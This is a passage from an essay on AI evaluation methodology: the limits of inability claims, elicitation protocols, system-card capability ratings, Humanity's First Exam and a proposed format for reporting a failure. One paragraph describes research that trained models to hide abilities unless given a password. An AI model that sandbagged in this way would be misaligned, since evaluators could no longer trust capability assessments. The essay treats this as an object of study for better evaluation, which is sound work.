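None of these scores shows how a model reaches its answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, come closer by using psychology experiments on topics such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Many of the experiments have no correct answer. The researchers gave 258 experiments from 100 published papers to 50 models, the newest from April 2026, and compared the models' average responses with people's. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's responses, compared with 93% when the researchers used one half of the participants to predict the other. On video experiments,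 the figures were 43% and 92%. As with Cohen's kappa, a close match would not prove that models and people use the same strategy, but gaps this large suggest that they often don't.

### Why inability is harder to show than ability

If a model writes a program that passes a thorough test, and it could not have copied the program, that one success shows it can write the program. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little time can also cause a failure. Elicitation is the effort to remove such obstacles and get the model to perform at its best.

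Suppose a model with the ability would reveal it in a particular test with probability e, while a model without it always fails. A failure then favors inability by a ratio of

1 / (1 − e)

If e is 0.5, the ratio is only 2 to 1. At 0.9 it is 10 to 1, and at 0.99 it is 100 to 1. Under the same assumptions, a success rules out inability. But nobody can observe e directly. In one earlier approach, *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Further training was the most effective method.

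The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14% after 20 attempts and 3% after 100. Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous if a user can recognize a success, because 300 independent attempts would produce at least one about 95% of the time.

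Extra attempts help most when the failures are random. A systematic error tends to recur on every attempt, so the evaluator has to change something else, such as the instructions or the tools. Knowing why the model fails makes it easier to choose what to change.

### How evaluators try to bring out abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for abilities that could cause serious harm. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for improving a model's performance. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is a program that guides the model through repeated rounds of acting and revising, or have several copies criticize one another.

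AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computing power would. An evaluator who skips these techniques could therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

The protocol also guards against overestimating a model's capabilities by having researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage. If they refined a prompt on the test questions, for example, a higher score might not carry over to other questions. AISI's researchers also record techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

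AISI relates the amount of elicitation to the people who might misuse a model. Some have little skill and a small budget, while others could build a system of many agents. The second group may get a model to do a task that the first group can't, so evaluators who report that a model can't do something should state how much help it had.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advises evaluators in its guidelines to correct failures that are easy to fix, which it calls spurious, and then see how the model does. A failure might be spurious if the model understands the task but keeps formatting a command wrongly. METR counts the remaining failures as real limits.

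METR acknowledges that this sorting can go wrong in two ways. Evaluators who dismiss a real limit as spurious will overestimate the model, and those who miss an easy fix will underestimate it. Some limits never appear as a specific failure that anyone could correct. METR hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but it calls the process labor-intensive and labels the guidelines version 0.1.

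Matched controls would make sorting the failures less subjective. For example, if a model fails because it misreads long error messages, shortening those messages should help mainly on the tasks that have them.

### Claims of inability in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its cards, OpenAI rates a model's dangerous abilities against levels called High and Critical. When OpenAI places a model below a level, it in effect claims that the model lacks the abilities that define that level.

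The November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol contains both kinds of claim. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for evaluations of different capability levels, such as High and Critical in biology. This is useful because a model that fails a test for the Critical level may still be at the High level.

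Releasing two related models together can also strengthen a claim that one of them can't do a task. If Astra passes a test that Sol fails, the test has a solution and the checking program accepts it. Sol's failure could still be due to poor elicitation, because Sol might need different prompts or tools from Astra.

Safety training can also hide capabilities, since a model that refuses a dangerous request can look like one that can't fulfil it. SecureBio, an organization that assesses biological risks, therefore tested several versions of Astra, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump.

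SecureBio also saw how much refusals can hide about a model's ability. An early version of Astra, tested with its external filters off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Someone who tested only the updated version would have learned about its safeguards but not its ability.

The team received access on October 26 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on November 13. METR allowed a month for its own kind of evaluation. A short deadline weakens any conclusion that a model lacks an ability, though it matters little when testers find one.

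Some of the biology tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card are designed to avoid memorized answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one of them, Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so the model can't have read them. But 21 results are too few to distinguish a modest ability from luck, and OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

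### Humanity's First Exam

Evaluations of dangerous abilities mostly measure a model's best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) instead measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

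The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Models answered each question six times without web search or code. To get full credit for a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly on four of the six attempts.

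Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for the five best:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One attempt at one question | 96% to 98% |
| Family solved at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| All 16 answers in a family right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one attempt and 92.4% on the strictest measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strictest measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

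The fall from 97.8% to 92.4% is smaller than it would be if Astra's errors were scattered at random. A model with a 97.8% chance of getting each question right would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. Astra's errors must therefore have been concentrated in a few families, as one would expect if many of them were systematic. The scores don't show whether the wrong answers also took the same form each time.

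In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) attributes 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Pictures appeared in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so answers to questions with pictures were at least about twice as likely to be wrong as answers to questions without them.

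Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text. It also brought only a small gain on pictures of animals with extra ears or legs. A plausible explanation is that reasoning can't recover a detail the model never picked up from the picture, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

#### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, used them to help define 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if it was simple and relatable, a failure looked absurd, and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

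Like other tests built from failures, the exam can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The five models made 20 attempts at each question, and a question was kept if at least one attempt failed. A question with a 1% chance of failure per attempt would be kept only 18% of the time, while one with a 50% chance would almost certainly be kept. A model that scores 97% on the exam may therefore do better on a random sample of easy questions.

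Selection may also affect the ranking. The panel included two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI. If models from one company tend to share weaknesses, the questions would be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead, though nobody has measured the effect.

People made mistakes too. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%. The raters' average isn't comparable with the 85.8% average, which requires 16 right answers.

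#### Other tests of seeing

Scores on easy visual questions depend heavily on which questions researchers choose. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three people and six models on tasks such as counting connected shapes. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of 85 problems (10.6%) at its highest effort setting, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, but no one could have predicted these results from scores on other questions that people find easy.

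Different models often fail visual questions in similar ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures into 11 causes, such as missing a decisive detail or misidentifying an object. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of their failures had the same cause. These causes describe what went wrong rather than the strategy that led to it, and some tasks may allow only one likely mistake.

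In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in all three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions. These results exclude GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later. Questions that every model fails are the most promising place to look for a limit the models share, but also for errors in the answer key, so people should check them first.

### A format for reporting one failure

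A reader can't tell from a score of 97% what the other 3% consists of. For an important failure, evaluators could publish a short report with enough detail for someone else to test the explanation. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting the results. The format below applies the same idea to a single failure.

The example is a model that miscounts mugs. The model and all the results in this report are invented. In one picture, seven mugs with steam and four without stand on a front table, and five more without steam stand on a table behind it. When asked how many mugs on the front table have no steam, the model usually answers nine, but the right answer is four.

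| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item family | 20 new pictures of mugs on two tables, drawn before anyone tested the model. Five people agreed on every answer. |
| Matched controls | The same 20 pictures with the back table empty. The right answers don't change, so these are controls for the effect of the extra mugs. |
| Repeated runs | Ten per picture. The model was right 124 times out of 200 with the extra mugs and 190 times without them. |
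| Best case and reliability | With the extra mugs, the model was right at least once on all 20 pictures and every time on seven. |
| Rival explanations | It includes the back table, overlooks the word "no", can't see the steam, or loses count. |
| Prediction | On 20 new pictures of lit and unlit candles, at least 70% of wrong answers will equal the number of unlit candles on both tables. |
| Retest date | March 1, 2027, or the next version of the model, whichever comes first. |

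The explanations predict different wrong answers. A model that includes the back table should answer nine. One that overlooks "no" should answer seven, and one that can't see steam might answer 11. One that loses count would more often answer three or five. If 61 of the 76 wrong answers match the total for both tables, the first explanation has much more support than the others.

In the control, where the back table is empty, the model is right 95% of the time, which is further evidence that it can see steam and count mugs. The control doesn't show whether the model ignores the words "on the front table" or can't tell which table a mug is on. Asking the model to list the mugs on each table would help distinguish these explanations.

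The evaluator has to make the prediction before running the new test. If only 30% of the wrong answers about candles match the total for both tables, the evaluator should drop the explanation or limit it to mugs. The 200 answers come from only 20 pictures, so any estimate of uncertainty should treat each picture, rather than each answer, as an independent piece of evidence.

Evaluations should state when each failure was last tested, because newer models may not fail in the same way. The website of SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to state that people outperformed every model. Nine people had averaged 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for Claude Fable. The SimpleBench team has since struck out that claim, so anyone who copied it without its date would now be repeating a withdrawn result as if it were current.

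### Cost, leaks and what users need

The main objection to such reports is the work involved. Generating the answers usually takes little compute. The mug report needs 400 answers for its main comparison, while one model's six runs through Humanity's First Exam take 3,264. Writing and checking matched items takes more effort because people have to do it, though software can help. Wu, Wang and colleagues use AI agents to convert published experiments into a common format, with a researcher checking each one, and report that a conversion takes about an hour.

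Evaluators can't write a full report on every error. They could save full reports for failures that recur and have serious consequences, or that support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For the rest, a count and a few examples may be enough.

Publishing the items creates another problem, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the exam's 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Keeping questions private slows leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from finding ambiguous questions or wrong answers, which are common in benchmarks. If evaluators published the rule for making an item family but kept the next set of items private, others could check the design and there would still be a fresh test.

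Google DeepMind is also running a public competition until December 15, 2026 to collect everyday questions that models still get wrong. This will keep the exam difficult as models improve. But because entrants look for failures, a lower score on a future edition might reflect harder questions rather than worse models.

Users whose tasks closely resemble the test need to know only how often a model is wrong. Other users also need to know which kinds of input it gets wrong. Suppose two models each make errors on 5% of a set of pictures, 10% of which are cluttered. The first is wrong equally often on every kind of picture, while the second is wrong on half of the cluttered pictures and none of the others. In a warehouse where 60% of pictures are cluttered, the first model will still be wrong 5% of the time, but the second will be wrong 30% of the time.

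The warehouse could discover this without any theory by testing both models on a few hundred of its own pictures. Testing would often be the better choice, since an explanation inferred from errors can be wrong, as happened with the Hermann grid. Knowing a model's strategy is most useful when such a sample is hard to get, because the important cases are rare or the conditions are about to change. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often face this problem, since they have to judge what a model might do for someone with better tools and more time. A model that fails only because it formats one command wrongly may succeed after a single correction.
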